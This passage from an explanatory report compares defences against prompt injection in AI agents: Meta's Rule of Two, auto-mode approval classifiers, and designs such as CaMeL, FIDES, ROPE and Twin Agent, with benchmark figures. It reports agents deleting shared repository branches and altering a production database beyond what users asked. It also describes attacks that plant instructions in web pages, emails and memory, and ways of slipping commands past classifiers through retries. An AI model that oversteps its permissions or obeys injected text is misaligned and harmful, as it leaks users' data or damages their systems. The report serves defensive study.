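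The web researcher can fill in forms and open any URL, so any information it has could leak. Meta limits the agent's access to private information "beyond the initial prompt", but the prompt itself can still leak. If Nadia gives it a client's address and asks it to look into planning objections nearby, a hostile page could get it to send that address to an attacker.

The coding agent can change live systems, so Meta filters what it reads. People can review text that the filter wrongly blocked. The filter has to identify the text's original author, or it would let through a stranger's email that arrives as an internal ticket, as in Zenity's attack on Cursor. A strict filter would block public bug reports and most documentation for outside software, which programmers often want an agent to read.

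An agent may also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first uses the internet without access to internal systems, then makes a one-way switch in which it gains that access and loses the ability to communicate. Any hostile text it read online is still in its context after the switch, so communication has to stay disabled for the rest of the session. Under Meta's wording, state changes should stay disabled too, though the example mentions only communication.

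### Harms that are not theft

Meta's original diagram showed the three properties as overlapping circles and labelled each overlap between two of them "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule because it covered harms that his trifecta leaves out, but he objected to that label. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm without access to private data or systems. He added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

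Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system. An agent without this property can write and communicate only where nothing important to its user's security is at stake, such as in a sandbox isolated from production. Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule consistent. Suppose an attacker's email gets Nadia's assistant to delete her drawings. In Willison's terms, the attack needs untrusted content and a tool that can delete files, but no private data or outbound channel. Under Ayzenberg's reading, the folder of drawings is a sensitive system, so the assistant has all three of Meta's properties and shouldn't have been working unsupervised. The same applies to an agent that can run code on her computer or spend her money.

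But the rule then depends on someone correctly deciding which systems are sensitive. The vending machine agent that GPT-Red attacked could set prices and cancel orders. A developer who considered only secret data sensitive might not have counted those abilities, yet GPT-Red got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents.

Ayzenberg also mentioned only harm to the agent's user. A web research agent with no private data could still post spam on other people's sites, and Meta lists spam among the threats that its rule doesn't address.

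The other two pairs also carry risks. An agent that reads untrusted text and private data but can't act can still mislead its user. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as less serious, but Nadia could lose a lot of money if a false summary persuades her to pay a builder's invoice into the wrong account. An agent with sensitive access and the power to act can do damage without any attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which a model deleted branches of a shared code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these to overeager attempts to help.

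### Do attacks work with only two properties?

Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a stronger-sounding criticism from Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher who contributes to OWASP, a project that publishes security guidance. At the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026, he called the trifecta and Meta's rule helpful heuristics but not complete defences, and said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties.

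The article doesn't name the research. Fogel may have meant a post Pillar Security published in May about an attack that led from prompt injection to a supply-chain compromise in Google's Gemini CLI, but nothing in the article confirms this. His firm's best-known case of one agent attacking another can't be the source, because Lisichkin (2026) published it in *I'll Just Call You* in August, after the talk.

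Whether Fogel is right depends on what he meant by an attack. For harms other than theft, Willison had already made the same point, and Meta had changed its diagram in response. For theft, the claim is doubtful, because stolen data has to reach the attacker somehow. If a theft appears to need only two properties, somebody has probably overlooked the third. In Elad Meged's attack on Anthropic's workflow, for example, the agent made no outbound connection to the attacker, but the workflow published its output.

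Fogel's other examples fit this explanation. He described attacks in which an allow-list had already approved the commands the attacker needed, and others in which an agent's output changed the limits of its own sandbox. In both, a restriction existed but didn't restrict the agent, so a developer who counts the agent's properties from a configuration file could miscount.

### Whether a new session is a fresh start

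Meta applies its limit to each session separately, which makes sense only if nothing harmful passes from one session to the next. In Nadia's delayed attack, the assistant saved the planted instruction in a session on Day 1 and obeyed it in another on Day 20, and each session could pass Meta's test.

Whether Day 1 passes depends on what "change state" means. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on a security blog, asks whether the phrase covers an agent's own internal state, a crucial question for agents with a persistent scratch pad. The assistant had read an outsider's message, and its existing notes about clients were private data. If the phrase does cover internal state, saving the note gave the assistant all three properties, so it needed approval to save anything.

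This reading is safer because a saved note can cause an action in a later session that the rule would have blocked in the current one. An SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos similarly recommends treating every write to memory as a security event and logging it. A log wouldn't keep the note out of later sessions, but it would help Nadia find out where it came from.

Applying the rule to an agent's whole history would close the gap, but after reading one message from an outsider, the assistant could never again both open private files and send email without supervision. A less drastic rule would count a session as exposed if anything in its context, including a saved note, derived from an untrusted source. The harness could then start a clean session by loading only notes that Nadia had written herself. In that session, the assistant would lack whatever clients had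 told it earlier. The harness would also have to label text by origin and keep those labels when the text was summarised.

Chromium's developers face a similar problem when one process passes data to a more privileged one. They can decode a complicated image file in a sandbox and pass on only a grid of pixels, which leaves much less room for an attack. An agent could likewise pass a date or a yes-or-no answer to its next session fairly safely, but a note in ordinary English could easily contain an instruction.

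Starting a second agent doesn't guarantee a session free of injected instructions either, if the first agent writes the opening request. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections passed in messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time.

### Asking a person to approve

Meta's rule allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions. Meta acknowledges that a user might confirm a warning without paying attention, and figures from Claude Code suggest that this is common. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. This rate is weak evidence by itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed, so many users have stopped reviewing commands altogether.

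In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of how well people review commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved the prompt.

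143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. People usually call this decline approval fatigue. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even early on. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may not have read them.

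Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Auto mode missed 116 commands in total, including those six. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent, hardly more than auto mode alone.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, so a developer guarding her company's database might refuse more often. The study may also have favoured the classifier. The replacement command was clearly dangerous and probably had little to do with the tester's task, so software that compares commands with the user's requests would spot it easily. Because the comparison covers only dangerous commands, it doesn't show how many harmless ones auto mode would have blocked.

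Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it paid for the study, makes the product that came out ahead, and published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. Its *Running auto mode in production* adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for small flaws in the design to explain, but an independent repeat with developers working on their own code would still be useful. Anthropic has since announced that auto mode will also become the default in most of its Claude apps, although the published data come only from Claude Code.

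Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because a model graded the harm.

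### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets tools that can only read or search run without checking with its classifier. It does the same for actions covered by narrow permissions the user has set, such as running a code formatter, and for edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them later. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because these would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

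The classifier is a language model too, so an attacker might try to manipulate it. Anthropic therefore gives it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the web page or email that contained the attacker's text and Claude's explanation of why an action is safe. If Claude tries to upload a file of passwords to an unknown site, the classifier can block the upload regardless of who suggested it. The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a value in a tool call came from. If Claude sends a report to an address that the user never mentioned, the address might have come from the company's directory or from an attacker.

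The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it considers the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless calls and missed 1.8 per cent of the attempted thefts. The two stages together blocked only 0.4 per cent of the harmless calls but missed 5.7 per cent of the thefts. Adding the second stage therefore lets more thefts through but reduces mistaken blocks, each of which forces Claude to retry or find another approach.

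Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and the full system missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

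Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81 per cent of the risky actions in 128 scenarios where the user's permission was ambiguous. Many of those actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. The two results are compatible because the study with paid testers used clearly dangerous commands. Auto mode seems good at spotting obvious danger but much worse at judging exactly what a user has authorised.

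### What the remaining 11 per cent means

After Anthropic published the study, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the harmful ones. That figure is a share of the dangerous commands an agent proposes, which should be rare in ordinary work. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker must first get text past the probes and persuade the model to propose such a command.

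An attacker who gets that far may have several chances, because Claude looks for another approach when the classifier blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks the user. If each of three attempts had an independent 11 per cent chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 30 per cent of the time. The real figure could be lower, because the classifier will tend to judge similar commands the same way, but an attacker who tailors each command to the classifier could succeed more often.

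A determined researcher can find such commands, as Johann Rehberger did in an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that began with a request to summarise a web page. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told him that the behaviour was working as designed.

Meta's exception requires a "reliable" means of validation. Judging by the testers, routine clicking clearly doesn't qualify. Auto mode is far better, but it misses one clearly dangerous command in nine, which is hard to call reliable when an attacker can choose the command. An agent with all three properties is therefore still at risk under either form of approval, and Meta's claim that its rule reduces risk "deterministically" doesn't extend to the exception.

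Human approval may work better if people make fewer and larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections presumably concern taste rather than safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. Nadia might read draft replies to clients carefully if the assistant showed her five a day, but she probably wouldn't if it also asked permission to open every file.

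### The objection that useful agents need all three

The Sophos author in SC Media calls the trifecta "the architectural cost of usefulness" because people want an agent to read their data, understand what is happening outside the company and act on it, which takes all three capabilities. He also says that pilot projects fail when companies restrict agents too tightly, though he gives no figures. Meta concedes that some uses in high demand won't fit its rule, such as a background process that can't stop to ask for approval.

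Chromium's experience supports part of the objection. In another document, Chromium's developers admit that insisting on the Rule of 2 prevents their colleagues from shipping features. Some of their own code also breaks the rule. On Windows, the process that handles network traffic is written in C++, reads data from anyone on the internet and doesn't run in a sandbox by default. The project prioritizes avoiding new violations while it works through the old ones, and it has removed some by rewriting code in Rust, a safer language. A company with agents already in use could set the same priority, but it couldn't remove its remaining violations by rewriting the model.

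One reply is that much useful work doesn't need each capability at full strength. Nadia's assistant can summarise her mail without sending anything. It can also send appointment reminders from her calendar without reading strangers' messages, as long as strangers can't add entries. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, meant for people at high risk, similarly gives up some features to restrict outbound requests. This approach works for tasks that a developer can separate, but not for an agent whose whole appeal is that the user can ask it to deal with anything.

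Anthropic leaves all three capabilities in place and tries to make attacks fail more often. The 720 attempts that failed against Claude in auto mode support this approach, though the attackers hadn't adapted them to that defence. Auto mode is a clear improvement for a programmer who would otherwise bypass all permission checks. But if a company could do the same work with an agent that has only two of the capabilities, using auto mode instead would mean relying on a classifier that sometimes errs rather than on the absence of the third capability.

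The Sophos author recommends assuming that an attacker will eventually take control of the model, and limiting the damage with controls outside it. For example, a separate program can hold the passwords and make the network requests, so that the agent never sees a password and can't choose where a request goes. These controls narrow a capability without removing it. They don't help when the attacker wants the agent to misuse a tool it legitimately needs.

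Some tasks require all three capabilities. When a client emails to ask for the latest drawings, the assistant has to read an outsider's message, open a private file and send it. If Nadia checks the recipient and the attachment before the email goes out, she is approving a single action that she understands. If she wants the assistant to answer such emails overnight, when nobody will be there to check, the software around the model has to make sure that the client's message can affect only which drawing the assistant sends.

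## Software designs that limit what injected text can do

Several research groups have designed software that enforces such limits. The agent keeps all three capabilities, but the software controls how untrusted text can affect private data and the tools that can send that data out. Most of these designs aim to ensure that an attacker who gains control of a model can't benefit from it.

### Two models, only one of which can act

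*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two large language models (LLMs). The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose Nadia asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it under a name such as VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and sends the privileged model only a notice that it is ready. The privileged model then has the controller display VAR2. If the email contains instructions to forward her files, only the quarantined model processes them, and it can't forward anything.

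Willison made one exception by letting the controller show the privileged model an answer that software can check, such as "invoice" from a fixed list of categories, because an attacker can't put a new instruction in such an answer.

He also called his solution "pretty bad". Such an assistant would be harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The quarantined model could also write a summary that persuades the user to paste her private data into the attacker's website.

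Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap. The privileged model chooses the steps, but the quarantined model supplies some of their values. If the plan is to find an email address in a document and send a file there, an attacker who has edited the document can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The controller then sends the file to the attacker, even though the plan itself hasn't changed.

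### CaMeL turns a request into a program

DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It keeps the two models and adds checks on the values that pass between them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just use more AI.

DeepMind's own example adapts easily to Nadia. She asks the assistant to send Bob the drawing he requested at their last meeting, and says that his address and the drawing's title are in the meeting notes. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

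```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title   = ask_quarantined("Which drawing did Bob want?", notes)
drawing = find_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=drawing)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags each value with its origin and the people who may read it. The quarantined model took the address and the title from the notes, so CaMeL tags both with the notes' origin. If outsiders can edit the notes, then the notes, the address and the title are all untrusted.

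The interpreter checks a policy before every tool call. Suppose Nadia's policy always allows reading, but allows sending only if she has listed the recipient as trusted and the recipient has permission to read the attachment. If she hasn't listed the recipient, the software asks her. The table compares the two designs.

| What the notes contain | Dual LLM | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's address, which Nadia has listed | Sends Bob the drawing | Sends Bob the drawing |
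| The attacker's address instead of Bob's | Sends the attacker the drawing | Asks Nadia |
| Bob's listed address, but the title of a confidential contract | Sends Bob the contract | Refuses, because Bob may not read it |
| Bob's real address, which Nadia hasn't listed | Sends Bob the drawing | Asks Nadia |

CaMeL can't distinguish an attacker's address from a genuine one that Nadia hasn't listed, so it asks her before sending the drawing to either. The attacker can no longer get the drawing without her approval, but she may approve it by mistake. If the attacker instead substitutes the title of another drawing that Bob may read, the policy allows the email and Bob gets the wrong drawing.

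Willison also says this design can improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that runs the larger, privileged model would then never see the user's files.

### Six patterns and what each forbids

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes both designs among six general patterns, with CaMeL as an example of "code-then-execute". All six aim to prevent untrusted text from triggering a harmful action after an agent has taken it in. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each pattern deliberately restricts the tasks an agent can do.

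| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker's text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Returning tool results to the model | Nothing the model does, if the text arrives in a tool result |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool calls outside a plan made before reading untrusted text | The content of planned calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Letting a model that reads an outside document use tools or pass free text to a model that can | The answer about that document, such as whether it is an invoice |
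| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that has tools | Values the quarantined model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | Steps outside a program written before reading untrusted text | Values the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | Keeping the user's prompt in the context after it has served its purpose | The action the prompt first led to |

Context-minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own prompt. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then removes the customer's words from the context before the model writes its reply.

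Developers can combine these patterns, which suit narrow jobs best. Nadia's harness could run a fixed program to answer clients' requests for drawings overnight. When the mail system authenticates a message as coming from a client's address, a quarantined model picks one title from the drawings already released to that client, and the harness sends that drawing to the address on file. An injected instruction could get the wrong drawing sent, but only to that client, and only one the client was entitled to see. A client who asked for anything else would have to wait until morning.

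### Labels for trust and confidentiality

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and blocks actions that would send it where its labels forbid. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work on this technique from 1976. It also counts both CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES as implementations of the Dual LLM pattern.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced, gives data two labels. The trust label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it:

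readers(x with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Nadia, her partner and client A may read one file, and Nadia, her partner and client B may read another, only Nadia and her partner may read a summary of both.

The harness checks the labels before each tool call. For a message m and a set of recipients R, a simple rule allows sending only if

R ⊆ readers(m), and the decision to send has label T.

The first condition requires every recipient to be entitled to read the message. The second requires that the context contained no untrusted text when the model decided to send the message. FIDES can also require the choice of recipient to be trusted, while letting the message include untrusted material, such as a summary of a web page.

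Each condition is useful alone. If only the first is met, an attacker could make the agent send messages, but only to people with permission to read them. If only the second is met, the agent could still send private data to someone not on the list of readers, but no attacker would have influenced the decision, so the user presumably wanted it sent.

A label stays attached to the conversation. In Johann Rehberger's attack on Gemini, a document made Gemini wait for the user's reply before saving false memories. Under FIDES's rule, the context would still have had label U at that point, so the harness would have blocked the save if it treated saving a memory as a consequential action.

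The same strictness would make an ordinary assistant nearly useless, because reading one stranger's email would block every consequential action for the rest of the conversation. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables, as the Dual LLM pattern does. FIDES hides only the parts that would lower the context's trust label, so the model might see a payment's date and amount but a variable name in place of its description.

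Sometimes the privileged model's next step depends on what a variable contains. Suppose Nadia asks it to check three emails and enter any meeting request in her calendar. FIDES can have a quarantined model check whether there is a request, and restrict its answer to yes or no. An attacker then controls at most one bit of the privileged model's input, or a few bits if FIDES allows a short list of answers. He could cause a false calendar entry, but he couldn't pass the privileged model a new instruction.

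### What the restrictions cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
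| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Across the four applications, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84 per cent of tasks without checks and 42 per cent with them. FIDES completed 50 per cent, so hiding text in variables recovered about a fifth of the loss caused by the checks.

Many of the lost tasks can't be recovered without weakening the rule. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule is meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. The models available in late 2026 would probably make even fewer mistakes like GPT-4o's, but they wouldn't complete more of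 the tasks that the rule blocks.

In the attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks and none succeeded against FIDES. (AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and judged none genuine.) The attack was a fixed text that named the agent's tools, so it wasn't adaptive. That matters less here than for a filter, because the policy check never reads the attacker's words. A bigger limitation is that the researchers marked every field that AgentDojo's attacks use as untrusted. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but developers must choose labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

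CaMeL similarly reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, ran it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash while testing their own design. CaMeL stopped every attack, which again used a fixed text, but completed only 30.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 61.9 per cent for the undefended agent. To save computing, they had cut the privileged model's retries from ten to three. They say the original paper reported about 35 per cent, so having fewer retries explains only a small part of the loss.

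### ROPE: letting the request decide whom to trust

Much of an assistant's work depends on details the user hasn't supplied. In one benchmark task, the user asks the agent to download a shared document from a link Lily emailed, summarise it and email her the summary. The request contains neither the link nor Lily's address. A rule that accepts only values from the request would block the task, but accepting any value the agent reads would let an attacker supply the address.

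*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the request to decide which sources the agent may rely on. Before the agent starts, a separate model called the router reads the request and some trusted account details, but no outside text. For each sensitive value, such as a payee or a recipient, the router sets a rule for where the value may come from. Depending on the task, the rule may accept values from the request, a sender the user named or the user's own records.

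While the agent works, ordinary software records where each piece of text came from. It relies on evidence such as an authenticated sender address and ignores any claims in the text about its source. Before any action that sends data or changes something, the software checks that each sensitive value appears in full in an accepted source. The agent can read any text and change its plan while it works.

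In Lily's case, the router listed her as a source, so ROPE accepted both the link and her address. DRIFT, an older defence, predicted Lily's address from the request alone, blocked her real one, and allowed the summary to be sent to the wrong address.

ROPE can also block actions the user wants. Another user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered.

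The main test used AgentDyn, a benchmark whose 60 tasks often require the agent to revise its plan after reading something. Across four models, fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of cases, compared with 37.4 to 61.8 per cent with no defence. ROPE completed 59 to 84 per cent as many tasks as the undefended agent, depending on the model.

CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks on any of the four models. A program written in advance can't easily adapt to what the agent finds, but that may not fully explain the result. In 22 of the 60 tasks, the request named the action and every detail, so CaMeL should have been able to finish at least some of those. The way the researchers connected CaMeL to the benchmark may also have contributed to the failures.

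ROPE's low attack rate depends partly on an expensive router, Claude Opus 4.8. When Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash instead, attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time, because that router relaxed far more rules. Forbidding the router to relax any rule below a preset default cut the rate to zero for every router they tried. But with the cheaper routers, the agent then completed at most 18.3 per cent of tasks, about half as many as with Opus.

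### Twin Agent: sending only short hints

Hu and colleagues take a looser approach. Their Explore Agent reads everything but cannot take any privileged action. The Safe Agent has the tools for privileged actions but reads no untrusted text except short hints from the Explore Agent. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has already done, so each hint only needs to cover the next step.

The design limits each hint to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test, and uses a detector to block hints that look like injections. It relies on the observation that successful attacks on recent models usually need a lot of text. Attackers may find shorter attacks that work, and Hu and colleagues say their design offers no formal guarantee.

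The table gives results for fixed attacks. SWE-bench is a set of real software bugs for an agent to fix, and the researchers added injections to the bug reports.

| Test and model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| | ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 61.9% | 41.5% |
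| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench with injections, GPT-5.2 | None | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

Twin Agent completed almost as many tasks as the ordinary coding agent but cost about twice as much to run. Hu and colleagues also tested a strict two-model design on SWE-bench, and it completed no tasks. Their version passed nothing from the quarantined model to the privileged one, whereas Willison's pattern allows variables and fixed categories to pass, so the result is weak evidence about how his design would perform.

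### Attacks written to beat these designs

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE with an automated attacker that rewrote each injection over six rounds, based on how earlier versions did against the running defence. On AgentDyn this had a negligible effect on ROPE, while the success rate against DRIFT rose from 7.1 to 28.5 per cent on one model. ROPE did well because it checks where a value came from, which rewording an injection can't change. New wording can still change what the agent tries to do, but ROPE applies the same check to every attempt.

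ROPE was less secure on AgentDojo, where the adaptive attacks succeeded 2.8 to 5.0 per cent of the time, about as often as fixed ones. Six rounds is also a short test. Some of ROPE's researchers helped build both AgentDyn and the automated attacker, so an outside team might find weaknesses that they didn't think to look for.

Hu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack only on SWE-bench. They had a model write hints intended to persuade the Safe Agent to delete a file or write a secret code into one. They planted instructions in the bug report for the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints word for word. In a separate test of this step, the Explore Agent copied the hint every time.

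In the full test, at least one hostile hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of them, or 4.7 per cent of all tasks. When the researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded, so the earlier successes seem to have depended on chance. The risk remains on a public repository, because an attacker can keep trying by filing more bug reports.

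The attack also didn't try to steal anything. A hundred characters may be too few to get a strong model to delete files, but they are enough for an email address. If the user had asked the agent to send a report to an address in a document, the Explore Agent could have passed on the attacker's address in a hint that looked normal. Unlike ROPE, Twin Agent doesn't check where the address came from.

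### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees mostly concern which actions an agent takes and where data goes, so an attacker can still corrupt the content the agent produces. A quarantined model that summarises three emails may obey an instruction in one of them to return an empty summary, and FIDES would deliver that empty summary to the right person. In a test of ROPE, a user asked the agent to summarise an article that Bob had posted and send the summary to Alice. Text in the article got the agent to send Alice a phishing link as well. Ma and colleagues had no rule to stop this, because the user had chosen Alice and a message can contain any text.

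Across both benchmarks, 51 fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 21, the harmful content went to a legitimate recipient, as it did with Alice. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to its own user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In the other seven, the user had let text that an attacker could write fully determine a sensitive value.

Qu and colleagues call the underlying problem a lack of judgement integrity, meaning that irrelevant additions to a document can change an agent's verdict on it. For example, an agent reviewing a paper shouldn't change its verdict because the author added a sentence saying that leading experts consider it the best in the field, since the paper's quality is the same. Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with full protection against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but none against such additions. They also credit it with no protection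 against malicious tools, since it assumes that each tool does only what its description says.

CaMeL's protection also depends on the quality of its policies. If Nadia lists a whole company as trusted, an attacker with an account there can receive her files. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain these policies. Willison says he has trouble thinking them through himself, even after two decades of working on application security.

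Information can leak even when every label is correct. Suppose an agent opens one web page if a client's file mentions a lawsuit and another if it doesn't. Neither address contains anything from the file, but whoever runs the site can tell whether it mentions a lawsuit from which page the agent requests. Costa and colleagues exclude such indirect flows from their guarantee, along with clues from timing and the size of network messages. Blocking them all would mean forbidding nearly every outside action after the agent had read anything confidential. An attacker usually learns much less this way than by receiving the file, but may only need the answer to one yes-or-no question.

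Finally, the designs give the user a lot of authority. CaMeL asks the user to approve an unlisted address, and the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study might well have approved that too. Most of the designs also treat anything the user types or pastes as the user's own instruction, so they would not reliably have stopped the delayed attack that began when the user pasted a contractor's message. Context-minimisation limits how long such text stays in the context, but the first action may already have done the damage.

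### From prototypes to products

The results for CaMeL, FIDES, ROPE and Twin Agent come from research prototypes and don't show that any widely used product had adopted one of these designs by late 2026. Microsoft has published a tutorial for FIDES, but Costa and colleagues tested the design only in AgentDojo's simulated applications.

Some commercial safeguards use parts of the same idea. Claude Code's auto mode keeps untrusted text from its classifier, much as the Dual LLM pattern keeps it from the privileged model. However, the model that proposes actions still reads that text. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts network requests, which is simpler than labelling every value but also blocks many harmless requests.

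To go further, a company would need reliable records of who wrote each piece of text, and its software would have to carry those records through to the tool call. Ma and colleagues say that many platforms already hold some of this information, such as authenticated sender addresses, but that coverage is uneven. A web page or shared file usually arrives as one block with no record of who wrote which sentence.

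The lost tasks are probably a bigger obstacle for a general assistant. A vendor whose model already resists most injections may not want to sell an assistant that won't pay the electricity bill. An agent built for a single job loses far fewer tasks, because its developer can list the permitted steps and recipients in advance.

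## Attacks and losses outside the laboratory

Most agents in daily use therefore still rely on models that resist prompt injection, filters and human approval, all of which sometimes fail. If attackers were widely exploiting those failures, there should be victims by now.

Much of the evidence people cite for such attacks doesn't involve a victim. A researcher's demonstration shows that an attack can work, and injected text on a public page shows only that somebody wrote it, perhaps as a joke. An attempted attack has a real target, and a confirmed loss means the attacker took or damaged something.

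Nearly all of the public record consists of demonstrations and pages containing injected text. Willison had listed 17 demonstrations by June 2025, including EchoLeak, and researchers have published many more since. The pages with injected text number in the thousands. There are few documented attempts by criminals. The best-documented loss, at the coding tool Cline in February 2026, involved stolen publishing credentials but no reported theft of users' data.

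### Injected text on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They reviewed the matches and found that more than half were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387, but those searches covered only pages with suspicious phrases, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

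About four-fifths of the Common Crawl injections were in the site operator's own content. A further 17.6 per cent were in material outsiders had supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8 per cent were in comments and other user posts. An attacker who doesn't control a site could use either of these last two routes. Across the full collection, 54 templates account for 95 per cent of the injections, so there are probably far fewer authors than injections.

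The table shows what the injections were apparently for. Some had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
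| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 |

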